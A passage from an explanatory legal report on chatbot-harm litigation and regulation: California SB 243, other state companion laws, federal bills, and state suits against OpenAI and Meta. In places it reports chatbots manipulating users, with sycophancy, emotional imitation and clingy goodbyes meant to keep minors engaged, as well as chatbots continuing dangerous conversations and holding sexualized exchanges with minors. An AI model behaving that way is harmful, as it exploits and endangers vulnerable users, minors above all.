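The crisis duty could matter most in suits over a death. Referrals like the ones OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would satisfy part of the duty, but a company's protocol must also address the harmful content itself. A company whose chatbot gave out a helpline number and then continued a dangerous conversation might break the law. Adam died before the duty took effect, so his parents can't use it.

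The rules for minors have two gaps. A minor who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every night would never reach the three-hour reminder. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the rules also apply only when the company "knows" the user is under 18, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Another California law should narrow the second gap from 2027 by requiring app developers to request a signal of the user's age and treating those that receive it as knowing the user's age range.

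An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more use or offering rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement, which was close to K.G.M.'s theory, before passing the bill. The final law regulates some of the dangers of a long relationship with a chatbot, but not most of the ways a company might create one.

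### Suing under the California law

California's SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). ZwillGen notes that the $1,000 minimum could make a suit worthwhile even when the financial loss is small.

The law doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a company knows that a boy using its companion app is 14, and the app never sends him the required reminder, although he talks to it for four hours a night on 100 nights. If each missed reminder is a separate violation and he can show that the violations injured him, he could claim $100,000. If the company's failure to build the reminder is a single violation, the minimum is $1,000.

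SB 243's remedies add to those under other laws, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). A company can't defeat an ordinary negligence claim just by showing that it sent every required reminder. A user could therefore sue under SB 243 over a missing crisis protocol and also use K.G.M.'s theory to challenge the training that made the chatbot hard to stop using.

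Assembly Bill 316, a second California law that took effect on the same day, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could argue, for example, that nobody could have predicted a particular reply from ChatGPT.

A chatbot company could challenge parts of SB 243 under the First Amendment, because the crisis protocol restricts what a chatbot says about one subject. The requirement to disclose that a chatbot is an AI should be easier to defend, since the disclosure is factual and short.

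### Which laws cover ChatGPT?

California's law probably covers ChatGPT because its definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company sells it. ChatGPT can remember a user and act as a friend, and people don't use it only for work. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also thinks the law could reach chatbots that weren't designed purely for social use. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies with general-purpose chatbots may remain unsure whether the law applies.

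New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI has a good argument that this exclusion covers ChatGPT, but Replika's maker would struggle to argue the same for its product.

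Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. Washington's House Bill 2225 comes closest to banning designs meant to make users emotionally attached. It bars companies from using manipulative techniques to keep minors in an emotional relationship with a chatbot, including making the chatbot act lonely or abandoned when a minor tries to leave. Some of the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and his coauthors recorded could break that rule if the user were a minor.

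| Law | In force | Who can sue | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees |
| New York's AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | The attorney general and consumers | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
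| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

Washington's Consumer Protection Act lets private plaintiffs recover only for injury to their business or property. A teenager's family might recover subscription fees under the act but would need a negligence claim to recover damages for depression. The new ban would still be good evidence of what a careful company should avoid.

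These definitions will probably cause more arguments as other states legislate. NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to have some of their key products exempted. A law that exempted general assistants would not cover the product at issue in most of the pending suits.

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, objects that many of the bills copy ineffective social media measures, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could leave companies with rules that differ from state to state. The objection is weaker against crisis protocols, because they address conversations in which the chatbot itself takes part.

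### The bills in Congress

Two federal bills would help chatbot plaintiffs, but neither has become law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, and unreasonably dangerous defective products, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. A plaintiff in federal court could then cite the law to counter Judge Kuhl's ruling that product liability law does not fit social media platforms. The negligence and warning claims would closely resemble the ones K.G.M. won. The bill had not moved past introduction by late August 2026.

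The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Senator Hawley's office announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026 (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Maria Raine and Megan Garcia attended the vote, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026).

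The full Senate had not scheduled a vote on the GUARD Act by early May, and no later vote has been reported. The act's ban would apply to AI companions, while its criminal penalties would apply to chatbots more generally. The penalties might therefore help a family suing OpenAI more than the ban would, because a court could use them to set the standard of care.

Congress could also take state protections away. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes an override of laws on AI development. That might block rules about how companies train chatbots but leave rules about break reminders in place.

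The wording could also affect ordinary negligence suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injury claims, because a duty of care is a kind of requirement. If Congress used similar language about AI, the Raines' negligence claim could face the same argument, even though it doesn't depend on an AI statute.

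The president has less power to do this alone, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to leave child safety laws out of the override they would propose to Congress. EPIC was still contesting the administration's efforts in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Tech Oversight says the GUARD Act would let states enact their own protections, which is the opposite of the Obernolte-Trahan draft's approach.

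### States as plaintiffs

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled the public about safety. Character.AI was settling with Garcia and other families that month, but a private settlement doesn't stop a state from suing over the same product.

In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight each filed in their own courts but share lawyers and large parts of their complaints. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

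The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite the company's safety pledges, the age ratings it gave its app, and warnings from whistleblowers. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count, unrelated to companionship, about tests of autonomous agents.

These complaints use K.G.M.'s theory as a supporting argument. The states allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion show OpenAI trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. K.G.M. sued over the addictive design itself, while the states also use it to argue that OpenAI's assurances were false.

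Because of that difference, the states can claim that OpenAI deceived people without persuading a judge that ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 doesn't cover what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising. But the states have to identify statements specific enough to be false. OpenAI can argue that a promise to care about safety is an aspiration, and that reasonable people know chatbots make mistakes. An age rating or a claim about a particular safeguard is easier to test.

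OpenAI responded to the suits by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections." If those protections often failed, a state could also try to use that statement against OpenAI.

### Why a state doesn't need an injured user

A private negligence suit is meant to compensate someone for harm, while a state's consumer protection suit is meant to punish or stop a business practice. The state therefore generally has to prove that the practice was deceptive or unfair, not that it made a particular person ill. The court can then impose a penalty for each violation.

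New Mexico, for example, sued Meta under its Unfair Practices Act, which forbids misleading statements about goods and services and allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). On March 24, 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty for each, for a total of $375 million.

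The judge had told jurors to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction. Under that instruction, the state had to show that deception affected young people's choices, but not that any of the 75,000 became depressed.

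Juror Linda Payton told Newsday (2026) that the number was a compromise, but she thought each child was worth the maximum penalty. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. A state suing OpenAI could calculate penalties in a similar way if its law allowed it, without a parent having to testify about a child's death. If a jury found that OpenAI had deceived 20,000 teenagers and each counted as one violation, a penalty of $5,000 per violation would total $100 million.

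State lawsuits can lead to much larger sums. In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a different case, after a jury found that the company had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### New Mexico's second phase

The March verdict decided only half of the child safety case. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to clean up but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and ruled against Meta on August 6, treating the platforms as the factory and the harm to children as pollution that had spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

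The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but he allowed five years and reduced the amount to reflect other companies' share of the harm. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

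Statistical evidence of causation is much easier for a state to use than for an individual plaintiff. An expert estimated that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. Biedscheid found the analysis reasonable, although Meta's experts said that research had not established such effects. A teenager suing with only that figure would fall well short of the 50% threshold, but a state with tens of thousands of depressed teenagers can use it to show a large public problem.

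The research described earlier includes no comparable estimate for chatbots, so a state would find nuisance harder to prove than deception in a case against OpenAI.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its AI chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with minors. Meta had been surprised that teenagers didn't use the chatbots as intended, but Biedscheid found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would misuse them. Families can quote that finding when OpenAI blames misuse, although it does not bind a California court.

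He was more cautious about the features that K.G.M. blamed, and refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay. He said that legislators should set rules for the whole industry and that such an order might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. Yet he did not discuss the First Amendment in the passage on chatbots, where he restricted what a company's own software could say. Meta could raise that issue on appeal, and the ruling would interest every chatbot company. The chatbot order might survive because it concerns sexualized and romantic conversations with children.

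### The states' federal trial

The other case that serves as a model for the OpenAI suits ended without a verdict. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, claiming that it had hidden the harmful effects of features designed to addict children. The trial also covered claims by 29 states that Meta had illegally collected data from children under 13. The eight-person jury's role was only to advise the judge (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

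Meta settled on August 26, about a week after opening statements. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers later approved the main agreement. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar restrictions and payments.

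The maximum is more than 4,000 times what Meta owes K.G.M. Spread over ten years, though, it comes to less than 1% per year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts at $201 billion.

Meta also promised daily time limits for teenagers, fewer notifications, better age checks, and an independent auditor. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal does not address infinite scroll, so the settlement is not a precedent on addictive design. But it shows that states can negotiate changes across a whole service, which K.G.M.'s damages award did not require.

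For chatbots, a settlement like Meta's could include age checks, session limits and an outside audit of how the company trains its models to respond to lonely users. OpenAI might prefer one agreement to fighting the nine states that have sued it in separate courts, but far more states settled with Meta. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that AI developers would not get "5-7 years to drag out" their plans for protecting young users.

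Even if OpenAI settled with every state, private suits such as the Raines' could continue. Meta's settlement left the claims of individuals and school districts in place, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicted that it would not stop the flood of cases against the company.
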